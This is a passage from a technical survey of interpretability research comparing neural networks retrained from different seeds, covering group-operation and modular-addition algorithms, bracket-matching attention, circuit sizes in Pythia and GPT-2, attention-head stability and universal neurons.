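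To distinguish the two accounts, Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the rearrangements of six cards. They found that most neurons took almost constant values on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They also replaced each neuron's output with the absolute value of its total. This should help if zero means "in the coset" and any other total means "not in the coset", because a single neuron then responds to both positive and negative totals. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

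Only experiments whose outcomes would differ under the two accounts could help resolve this disagreement. More seeds could not, because both teams had already studied dozens of runs, and in every run the same weights could be interpreted as either representations or cosets.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both teams had seen part of a larger structure. In their networks, the matrices of a representation permute a small fixed set of vectors. For the standard representation of S5, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices rearrange just as the group rearranges five cards. The description in terms of the representation and the one in terms of cards therefore describe the same mechanism.

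They tested this explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the program has to be faster. For 45 percent of their S5 networks, it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy and ran three times as fast as trying every pair. The earlier explanations alone yielded no useful guarantee. For the other 55 percent of networks, the explanation may be incomplete, or it may be right but too imprecise to guarantee that accuracy.

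### One algorithm or many

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) similarly try to unify Clock and Pizza. They claim that both are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

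The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no divisors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it to the next place on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than twice 59. The nearest neighbors of 10 are then 3 and 17. At frequency 3, adding 20 moves a number to the next place, so the nearest neighbors of 10 are 30 and 49. A neuron that responds most strongly to 10 also responds to its neighbors, but those neighbors differ between frequencies, so 10 gets the most support when the network adds up the evidence from all its circles.

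The theory also says how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m frequencies drawn at random, the right answer's score beats every other score by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.6, so five random frequencies suffice. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, and the team found this kind of growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli.

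In a later paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally at all. They grouped the neurons of the first layer after attention by frequency and examined the shape that each group's activations trace out over all inputs. In both kinds of transformer the shape was usually a disc, which is what adding the two embeddings produces. They found a disc even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In networks that receive the two inputs side by side, without adding them, the shape was a torus (the surface of a ring).

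The two kinds of transformer still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed the 2023 measurements for their own networks and found a clear difference between the groups, although neither measurement could classify every network. Some neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also contain a term that adding the embeddings alone would not produce.

Whether two of these networks are "the same" therefore depends on the level of description.

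| Level of description | Do networks trained on modular addition agree? |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | No, they vary with the seed |
| How the network combines the inputs | Zhong and colleagues distinguish Clock from Pizza, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute this |
| Shape of the first layer's activations | Usually a disc in both kinds of transformer, a torus in networks that keep the inputs separate |
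| Abstract algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |

The right level of description depends on the question. Predicting which sums a damaged Pizza network will get wrong requires knowing its frequencies, because errors are most likely when the two numbers being added lie nearly opposite each other on the remaining circles. The abstract algorithm is the same for every network, so it can't be used to predict those errors, but it is more useful for predicting what a new run will contain.

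An abstract description fits more networks, so it needs a test that it could fail. The predicted number of frequencies is one such test. Since Stander and colleagues found exact cosets for rearrangements, McCracken and colleagues also suggest that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on every group. This is still a conjecture, because they did not test the many groups that lie between modular addition and rearrangements.

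### Brackets without a stack

Attention patterns can vary between networks even when the task seems to call for one particular pattern. One such task is checking whether a string with several types of bracket is balanced. For example, "[()]" is balanced but "([)]" is not. The usual method keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and each closing bracket must match the most recent entry. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last unmatched bracket.

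In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a transformer needs such a pattern to predict which brackets can come next. They studied two-layer networks whose first layer supplies only each bracket's type and nesting depth. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a network can be optimal for strings of every length only if its attention is balanced, meaning that the two brackets in a matching pair cancel each other's influence on later predictions.

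The proof inserts extra matching pairs of brackets into a string. A pair like "()" never changes which brackets can come later, however many times it appears. If each copy shifted the network's output slightly in some direction, enough copies would make the prediction wrong, so the net shift must be zero.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight. For example, if the network represents matching brackets by opposite values, the contributions of "(" and ")" in the string "[()" cancel, and only "[" remains. A later part of the network can use this to determine that the next closing bracket must be "]". The network therefore solves the task even though its attention pattern appears to ignore the string's structure.

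In practice, standard training produced many different second-layer attention patterns in networks with at least 97 percent accuracy, and typical patterns did not look like a stack. Networks with more balanced attention tended to generalize better, and penalizing imbalance during training improved performance on longer strings.

Comparing only their attention patterns could therefore make these networks look unrelated, even though they share the property that makes them work. Wen and colleagues criticize "myopic" methods, which interpret one head or weight matrix in isolation. They do not object to studying how the parts of one network work together.

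### Predicting the rule from the heads

The networks described so far all solve the same task, whatever their internals. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks that agree on familiar data but disagree on new data. They tried to predict each network's behavior on the new data from its attention on the familiar data. The study, which Saphra coauthored, applies her proposal to treat variation between runs as evidence.

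The task was to classify strings of a single type of bracket as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "()))". The new strings, such as "())(", satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule, so a network that accepts them is using the counting rule.

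The team trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer and three strengths of weight decay. For each of the 18 settings, they paired each of five seeds for the starting weights with each of three seeds for the order of the data. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings.

On the new strings, 24 percent of the networks always followed the counting rule, and 10 percent followed the nesting rule at least 90 percent of the time. Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified new strings by their first symbol, although they could not have relied on that shortcut for the familiar strings. Many of the remaining networks fell between the two rules. With the same settings, two networks that differed only in starting weights or only in data order could differ by more than 90 percentage points in the share of new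 strings they rejected.

Li and colleagues then looked at where each head attends at the end of a string. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", the third bracket is a violation. A hierarchical head is one whose attention separates violations from other positions on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both. The two main types are violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to the violations, and sign-matching heads, which do so only if the last position is a violation and otherwise attend more to the other positions.

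Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected more than half of the new strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68 percent had such a head. Some networks apparently followed the nesting rule without one, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that uniform attention can be enough.

### A pattern that works against its own prediction

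Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions and measuring how the answers on new strings changed. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at following the rule, as expected if the heads carry it out. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at following it, which means those heads had been suppressing the rule even though they helped to predict it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its attention with an average pattern, gave the same result.

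This reversal depends on how the team classified the heads. It appears for heads that are sign-matching on the new strings, but when the team sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to attending to violations on the new ones. Hierarchical heads predict the rule under either classification, but only the classification on new strings gives evidence that some of them suppress it.

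The presence of a head can predict that a network follows a rule even when the head's output works against the rule, if the head and the rule-following behavior have a common cause. A network that follows the nesting rule probably tracks nesting depth somewhere, so a head that responds to depth would be a sign of that tracking, whether or not its output helps. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either side effects of learning the nesting rule or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are vestigial, because weight decay, which tends to remove unused structure, made them more common.

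The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average. A researcher who tested only on these strings would have concluded that the heads hardly matter.

### Seeds as a natural experiment

A natural experiment uses variation outside the researcher's control to study something that is hard to vary directly. Researchers can't just make a network learn the nesting rule with or without a certain head. But different seeds produce different heads and rules while the training recipe stays fixed. If certain heads and the rule occur together across seeds, differences in data or architecture cannot explain the correlation.

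The 270 bracket networks do not all share a training recipe, which creates confounding. Suppose that 90 percent of networks trained with recipe A have the head and 90 percent follow the rule, that both figures are 10 percent for recipe B, and that the head and the rule are unrelated within each recipe. In an equal mixture of the two, 82 percent of networks with the head follow the rule, compared with 18 percent of those without it. The head predicts the rule in this mixture only because it indicates which recipe a network was trained with.

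Something like this did happen in the full population, where one-layer networks had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule. Li and colleagues measured the problem with the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the rule above a randomly chosen one that does not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor of the nesting rule | Unseen networks, familiar settings | Unseen networks, unseen setting |
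|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the predictor had already seen networks with the same depth and weight decay, these settings were more useful for predicting the rule than looking inside the network. When the team held out all 30 networks with one combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were nearly useless, but the heads still predicted the rule fairly well. These 30 networks differ only in their seeds and in the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule. The evidence comes from only six combinations, because in the other three all the networks were on the same side.

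A second experiment avoids the problem. The team analyzed 79 language models that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their seeds. In the training data, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main verb's auxiliary to the front always gave the right question. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." The main-verb rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

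Of the 79 models, 59 had an early head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences. The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that about 45 of these 59 models favored the main-verb rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head. The head therefore helps predict which rule a model favors, but not reliably. Ablating it changed the models' behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

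Using the same recipe for every run rules out confounding by the recipe, but not by other properties of the network. The seed changes all the starting weights, and with them everything the network learns, so the head and the rule may both result from something nobody measured. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict how the next run from the same recipe will behave. Establishing that the head causes the rule would require intervening on the head itself, and in these 79 models that intervention had almost no effect.

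## Attention heads and circuits in retrained language models

Researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm of a network that adds numbers, but not of a language model. Studies of retrained language models therefore compare narrower properties of attention heads: what they do (function), how many are involved in a task (size), which layer they are in (location) and when they form during training (timing). Function, timing and location are among Trott's axes of correspondence. Models that agree on one property may differ on another, and the main studies measure different properties.

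| Study | Models | What it compares between runs | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Ten runs of Pythia-160m, five of GPT-2 small | How many heads it takes to switch the model's answer | Function and size |
| Bali and colleagues | 26 architectures, with 50 or 5 runs each | How similar the heads' attention patterns are | Location |
| Trott | Nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes | When and where heads attend to the previous token | Timing and location |
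| *Start Making Sense(s)* | Nine runs of Pythia-14m | When and where heads attend to a word that settles another word's meaning | Timing and location |

### Switching an answer

He and colleagues test a set of heads with an interchange intervention. They patch the heads' outputs from the John sentence into the Mary sentence and check whether the model now prefers John. Because they patch only at the last token, their "circuit size" leaves out heads that act at earlier tokens, for example by detecting that a name has occurred before. It also leaves out later heads that only respond to the patched heads' outputs. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set consists of three heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name, and it excludes the later heads that copy the right name into the answer. A circuit size of one therefore means that a single head at the last token can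 carry the information about which name to choose, though the full circuit may include other heads.

The method of finding circuits also has to be the same for every run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that two methods, applied to the same model and task, returned sets of components with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23.

### Ten runs of one recipe

The two Pythia-160m models described earlier, one needing a single head and the other apparently five, are the extremes among ten models. He and colleagues tested each of the 144 heads in every run on the same 1,000 sentence pairs, then searched for larger sets of heads that succeed on more than 90 percent of the pairs.

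| Run | Accuracy | Success rate of the best single head | Heads in the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 2 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 86.5% | 2 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 75.4% | 3 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 67.3% | 2 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 61.4% | 2 |
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 5 (smallest found) |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 27.7% | 3 |
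| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 |

The set sizes of one, two and three heads are exact for these sentences, because the team ruled out every smaller set. A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of set size. Seeds 5 and 8 differ by half a percentage point in accuracy, but the best single head switches the answer on 23.6 percent of pairs in one and 97.8 percent in the other.

Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the recipe produces a model in which one head is enough. One head was enough in two of the ten, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 56 percent for the true share.

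A run that concentrates one task in a single head may spread another task over several. He and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The teacher near the doctors". The original run's best single head for names is among the three weakest across the runs, but its best head for agreement is among the three strongest, switching 73.4 percent of the verbs. In seed 7, the best head switches 67.3 percent of the names but only 15.2 percent of the verbs. Across the ten runs, the search found sufficient sets of two to four heads for agreement and for choosing "she" or "he" after a person's name.

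Induction gave a different result. The prompts were random words in which one pair had already occurred twice, and the model had to complete the pair a third time. All ten runs were at least 98.9 percent accurate, but the search found no sufficient set of fewer than twelve heads in any run. A likely reason is that many heads do this job in parallel, so the unpatched heads outweigh the patched ones. Every run can therefore contain an induction head without any single head being enough to switch the answer.

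### How a cutoff makes circuit size jump

Let μ(S) be the share of sentence pairs on which patching the set S succeeds, and let τ be the cutoff. The size of the circuit is

M(τ) = the number of heads in the smallest set S with μ(S) > τ.

A small change in the success rate can change M, the number of heads in the circuit, by a whole head. He and colleagues followed one GPT-2 run through the second half of its training. At five checkpoints, the best pair of heads succeeded on 95.8, 93.7, 94.4, 94.0 and 96.3 percent of sentence pairs. With a cutoff of 95 percent, the circuit had 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2 heads. With a cutoff of 90 percent, two heads would have been enough at all five checkpoints.

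A cutoff can also make runs look more alike than they are. The next table gives the best success rate of any one, two or three heads in the five retrained GPT-2 models and in OpenAI's original.

| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
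| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% |

With a 90 percent cutoff, all five retrained models need exactly two heads. With a 91 percent cutoff, seeds 49 and 343 would need three. Their rates are exact for the 2,048 sentence pairs in the test, but a new sample of that size would typically move them by about 0.65 points, so with two heads they might miss even the 90 percent cutoff on other sentences. OpenAI's model needs three heads, but that isn't evidence of variation between seeds, because the retrained models learned from a different collection of web text and scale their attention scores differently.

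Some of the Pythia sizes are just as sensitive. The best head in seed 9 is 1.1 points short of the cutoff, about one standard error for 1,000 sentence pairs, so a new sample could turn this two-head run into a one-head run. Seed 3's size is affected by the model's low accuracy. Copying the output of every head at the last token reproduces the model's answer to the other sentence, so the success rate of the full set equals the model's accuracy, which is about 90.6 percent for seed 3. That is barely above the cutoff, so its three heads have to do almost as well as the full set to reach it, while three heads in a more accurate run can reach it with a success rate well below the full set's.

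In seven of the runs in the Pythia table, a single head switches at least 61 percent of the answers, and in the other three no single head reaches 30 percent. This gap doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff. Publishing the best rate for each number of heads lets readers see which differences between runs are large and which come from the cutoff.

### What it costs to certify a size

The distance from the cutoff also determines how many trials a claim about size needs. The claim "some set of at most two heads is sufficient" is true if at least one such set works. He and colleagues designed a test for such claims that scores every candidate set by how much better a success rate above the cutoff fits the results so far than a rate at or below it. The claim passes when the average score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of passing a false claim below 5 percent.

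If the best set has success rate μ, any test with this guarantee that is sure to pass the claim eventually needs on average at least

ln 20 / [μ·ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ)·ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))]

trials. For a cutoff of 0.9 and a small gap, this is about 0.54/(μ − 0.9)², so halving the gap quadruples the cost. The best pair in seed 81 succeeds on 97.5 percent of sentence pairs, and the formula gives a minimum of about 70 trials. The best pair in seed 343 succeeds on 90.5 percent, which raises the minimum to about 19,000. The actual test took a median of 391 trials for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343, although the certified claim is the same.

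Showing that no smaller set of heads works takes more trials, because the test has to rule out every smaller set. In the seven larger models the team audited, ruling out all single heads took 672 to 2,560 trials. Ruling out all pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000 trials in the models where the team tried it.

Measuring a circuit's success rate on the same data used to choose it can make the circuit look smaller than it is. For the Pythia runs, the team examined 855 claims that one head fewer would be enough, all of them false for every set of heads their search had proposed. The search chose those sets using 256 sentence pairs. If the team had trusted the success rates on the same pairs, they would have accepted 151 of the claims, or 18 percent, because the set that scores best among many on a small sample often does so by chance. With the certificates, these claims passed in only 0.1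 percent of simulated audits.

### Thirty networks with no search and no sampling

The search may have missed a smaller set in the Pythia run with five heads. He and colleagues removed this uncertainty in 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update their hidden units at each step. Each network had six hidden units and read six binary digits, reporting whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy.

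The interventions copied hidden units instead of heads. Suppose a network has processed 110, which contains an even number of 1s, and a copy of it has processed 100, which contains an odd number. The researcher replaces the values of some of the network's hidden units with those from the copy, then gives the network 010. If those units encode whether the count so far is odd or even, the network should now combine odd with odd and output "even". Without the intervention, it would output "odd".

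There are only 64 sets of units and 512 combinations of digits, so the team could compute every success rate exactly. With a cutoff of 90 percent, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. These differences cannot be due to a missed set or an unlucky sample, although the cutoff may exaggerate some of them. So retrained networks can give identical answers while spreading the same information over different numbers of units.

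### Circuit size within a single run

Circuit size also changes during training, even when accuracy stays high. He and colleagues measured the original Pythia-160m run at 28 checkpoints before the end of training. From step 20,000 onward, accuracy on the names task stayed between 94 and 100 percent, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. The smallest set of heads they found ranged from one head to five, and its size changed twelve times between neighboring checkpoints. Seven of these changes were between one head and several, which the team could verify by testing every head, but the other five were between sets of several heads and depend on the search.

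This one run therefore covered the same range of sizes as the ten finished runs. Part of the difference between finished runs may come from when their training happened to stop, and a researcher with a single checkpoint can't tell this from a lasting difference between seeds. Testing several late checkpoints of each run would help separate the two.

Across all ten runs and four tasks, the team compared 161 pairs of neighboring checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy. At the 90 percent cutoff, the number of sufficient heads changed in 66 pairs, while the head with the largest average effect changed in only 21. A claim about which head matters most is therefore more likely to hold at the next checkpoint than a claim about how many heads are sufficient.

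### Matching heads by their attention patterns

The circuit studies cover a few tasks. Bali and colleagues instead compared every head in a model with the heads of retrained models, without choosing a task. They trained small GPT-style models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, some of them without the feed-forward layers that normally follow attention. They also trained models of the GPT-2 small size, with 12 layers. There were 50 runs for each of the 24 smaller architectures and 5 for each of the two larger ones. (The count of 26 treats two versions of the training algorithm as separate architectures.)

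The measurement starts with a head's attention pattern on a prompt, written out as one long list of numbers. For head h in a reference run and head j in the same layer of another run n, let c(h, j) be the cosine similarity of their lists, averaged over 100 prompts. The stability of h is its best match in each other run, averaged over those runs:

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ over runs n of [ max over heads j of c(h, j) ].

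Taking the maximum score makes the comparison independent of how the heads are numbered, but two heads in the reference run can match the same head in another run. A high average therefore does not show that every head has its own counterpart. All the comparisons also use the same reference run, so an unusual one would affect every score.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The other deep models had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

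The team also compared each head with heads in every layer of the other run. Most heads still matched best with a head at the same depth, though those in the middle layers often matched heads in neighboring layers. This is good evidence that heads resemble others at a similar depth, because it depends on which head scores highest and not on how high that score is. It does not show that the matched heads do the same job.

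Bali and colleagues also found that AdamW, a training algorithm that applies weight decay separately from its other adjustments, gave clearly higher stability than plain Adam in the deeper models and in all models without feed-forward layers, with almost no change in performance. They then removed heads one at a time and concluded that unstable heads become more important in later layers. The evidence for this is weak because the correlations within layers were small and noisy. With eight heads in a layer, correlations between even two unrelated measurements would have a standard deviation of about 0.38.

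### What unrelated heads would score

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a chance-match baseline, which Bali and colleagues do not report. The baseline is probably far above zero, because attention weights are never negative and add up to 1 for each token, so any two patterns overlap somewhat.

Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another that attends only to the previous token. On the first token, both can attend only to that token itself. For a prompt of n tokens, the cosine similarity of their patterns is

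√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n).

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to greater variability on longer prompts. At least part of the fall could be due to a falling baseline. The baseline score for two heads that do different things is 0.68 at 5 tokens and 0.30 at 50, even though neither head has changed.

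Heads that share part of their attention pattern can score much higher. Suppose two heads each give 80 percent of their attention to the first token of the text. One gives the rest to the previous token, and the other gives it to the current token. From the third token on, the cosine similarity of their attention weights is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, even though the remaining 20 percent does not overlap.

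The baseline also depends on how sharply heads focus. A head computes a score z for each token and gives it a weight proportional to e^z. If the scores of two unrelated heads follow bell curves with standard deviation s, the cosine between their weights on a long prompt is roughly

e^(−s²).

This gives 0.78 for s = 0.5 and 0.37 for s = 1. The published settings for the 8-layer models imply that s is about 0.64 before training, so unrelated heads with random weights would reach about 0.66 even without a search for the best match. Trained heads have different scores, so 0.66 is not the baseline for the finished models, but it shows that a value near 0.70 need not reflect anything the runs learned in common.

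The same formula suggests another explanation for the effect of AdamW. Weight decay keeps weights small, which tends to make s smaller and attention more even, making all heads more alike regardless of function. This would also explain why layers with larger query weights, which help determine attention scores, were less stable in all 18 architectures with more than two layers. Training with AdamW may really make heads more similar across runs, but the published scores do not distinguish this from a higher baseline similarity among all heads.

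The dip in the middle layers is ambiguous in the same way. Bali and colleagues found that, within a single model, heads in the early and late layers resemble one another more than those in the middle do. A head in an early layer therefore has many similar heads it could match in any other run. A useful control would be to find each head's best match among the other heads in its own layer of the same model. If its best match in a retrained model is no closer than this one, the comparison has not identified a counterpart.

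### Is the residual stream more stable?

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers take as input. Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream varies less between runs than the attention heads that add to it. This is plausible because two runs could divide the same computation differently among their heads and still produce a similar total.

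But the team used different measures for the two results, best-match cosine for heads and centered kernel alignment (CKA) for the residual stream. CKA is high when inputs that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's. Rotating the activations does not change it, and it compares a whole layer at once, while the cosine compares heads individually. Because the two measures are on different scales, a CKA of 0.9 does not show greater stability than a cosine of 0.7.

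CKA also has a chance level. With the simplest form of CKA, two unrelated sets of random activations, measured on n inputs in d dimensions, score about d/(d + n). With 100 inputs and 512 dimensions, this is 0.84. Bali and colleagues used a different form of CKA, and real activations usually vary in far fewer than 512 independent directions, so their chance level could be quite different. The 0.84 figure also assumes one activation vector per prompt. Using every token would make n much larger and the chance level lower.

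A researcher could test the claim that the residual stream is more stable by applying CKA to both the residual stream and the heads' outputs, on the same inputs, and comparing each result with its own baseline. Until then, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis.

### Previous-token heads form on schedule

Trott looked for one specific pattern, attention to the previous token. He used nine runs of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and had them read English stories. Each head's score was the average share of attention that it gave to the token just before the current one. For a sentence of n tokens, this is

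R = 1/(n − 1) · Σ A(i, i − 1), for i = 2 to n,

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. This score has a direct meaning, so no matching between runs is necessary.

In every run, the highest score in the model rose steeply around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion training tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95 percent of the variance in these scores. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was faster and reached a higher peak.

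The layer containing the strongest previous-token heads was less predictable. In Pythia-14m, it was layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. It varied even more between model sizes, although the strongest heads tended to be in the middle layers.

The evidence on timing is strong but coarse. Early Pythia checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so two runs whose heads formed at steps 600 and 900 would look the same. The curve also shows the highest score in the model at each checkpoint, which may come from different heads at different times. Trott notes that he measured only attention and did not test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions. The study therefore supports claims about when the pattern appears and, less strongly, where it appears, but not about what the heads do.

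### Word-sense heads may be the same heads

*Start Making Sense(s)*, by Pamela Rivière and Trott, concerns a more complicated ability. The word "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", and a model has to use the preceding word to tell these meanings apart. The researchers measured the distance between a model's internal representations of "lamb" in pairs of sentences and checked how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

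In the main release of Pythia-14m, two heads in layer 3 began attending to the informative word at about the time this ability improved. When the team put extra words after the informative word, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of", like a previous-token head. Disabling the attention of these two heads damaged the ability more than disabling two other heads in the same layer, which is evidence that they contribute to it in this particular model.

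The team repeated the attention measurements, but not the ablations, on nine retrained copies. In every copy, the ability and the attention to the informative word changed sharply at similar steps. Attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the rest.

These results closely resemble those for previous-token heads in the same family of models, and the two studies may have measured some of the same heads. In the original sentences, the informative word always comes directly before the ambiguous one, so any previous-token head would score high. Repeating the "sort of" test on the nine copies would show which have a head that finds the informative word at a distance. Ablating that head would then show whether it has the same function as the one in the main release.

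### Heads that keep their place

Whether a head's location stays the same between runs depends on which part of training the researcher repeats. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes three training runs of the same transformer body, which has 144 heads. The runs differed in their initial word embeddings, the order of their data and their tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

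When the body started with random weights, the three runs shared no induction heads or previous-token heads, even though each head started with the same weights in all three. The heads' starting weights therefore did not by themselves determine which heads took on these roles. The lack of overlap is about what we would expect by chance when a few of the 144 heads take on a role in each run.

When the body had already been trained on language in an earlier stage, the induction heads were in nearly the same places in every run, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.83 to 0.87. The induction heads common to all three runs were exactly those already in the body before these runs. Previous-token heads overlapped less, at 0.44 to 0.63, because new ones formed in some runs.

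Looking up a head by its index can work for models that inherit a trained body, but not for models trained separately from random weights. Agreement between models with a common ancestor shows only that later training left the heads in place, not that another pretraining run would put them there.

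## Neurons, directions and probes in retrained models

GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads but 98,304 neurons in its feed-forward layers, too many to identify by hand in several runs. Researchers therefore match neurons automatically, by feeding the same inputs to two models and correlating their neurons' activations. The method comes from earlier work on image classifiers.

### Matching units one to one

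Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained an image classifier four times from different starting weights, reaching between 58.6 and 58.9 percent accuracy each time. They then correlated each unit in one run with every unit in the same layer of another run, over the whole validation set.

"Convergent Learning" (Li et al., 2015) paired units across two training runs in two ways. One method matches each unit with the unit it correlates with most, even if that unit is already taken. The other gives every unit its own partner and maximizes the total correlation. In the first layer, which has 96 units, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some units had an almost perfect counterpart in the other run and others had no close match.

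Where the two methods disagreed, the exclusive pairing was often much worse. The team suggests that runs may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one run represents faces with six units and another with five, the exclusive pairing must match the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one. Both runs may still cover the same subspace, meaning the set of all weighted combinations of a few directions. From further experiments, the team concluded that the runs share such subspaces but not the individual units that span them.

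Later work cast doubt on the shared subspaces. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of neurons that span the same subspace in two retrained classifiers, and found less similarity than researchers generally expected.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied unit matching to five runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, using activations on 100 million tokens. They score a neuron i in one run by its excess correlation with the four other runs:

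ϱ(i) = average over runs m of [ max over neurons j of ρ(i, j) − max over mixtures k of ρ(i, k) ].

The first term is the neuron's best correlation with any neuron in run m. The second is its best correlation after the team replaced the neurons in each layer of run m with an equal number of random mixtures of them. The mixtures contain the same information, but none of them is a real neuron. Subtracting this baseline corrects for lucky matches and shows how much individual neurons matter. A high excess is hard to reach, since even a neuron with a best match of 0.9 has an excess of only 0.45 if its baseline is 0.45.

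Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this cutoff is not principled. By this definition, 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal, or about 1.3 percent, compared with 1.26 percent in Pythia-160m and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. A neuron that matched well in one run usually matched well in all of them. For universal neurons, the gap between the best and worst of the four matches averaged 0.105.

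Most universal neurons are inactive on most text and respond strongly to something specific, such as one word, a comma just before the current token, or medical writing. GPT-2 medium has a universal neuron for each of 18 of the 26 letters, which responds to that letter and to tokens starting with it. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) also found that more interpretable neurons tend to have closer matches in other models, although the relationship was weaker in language models than in image models.

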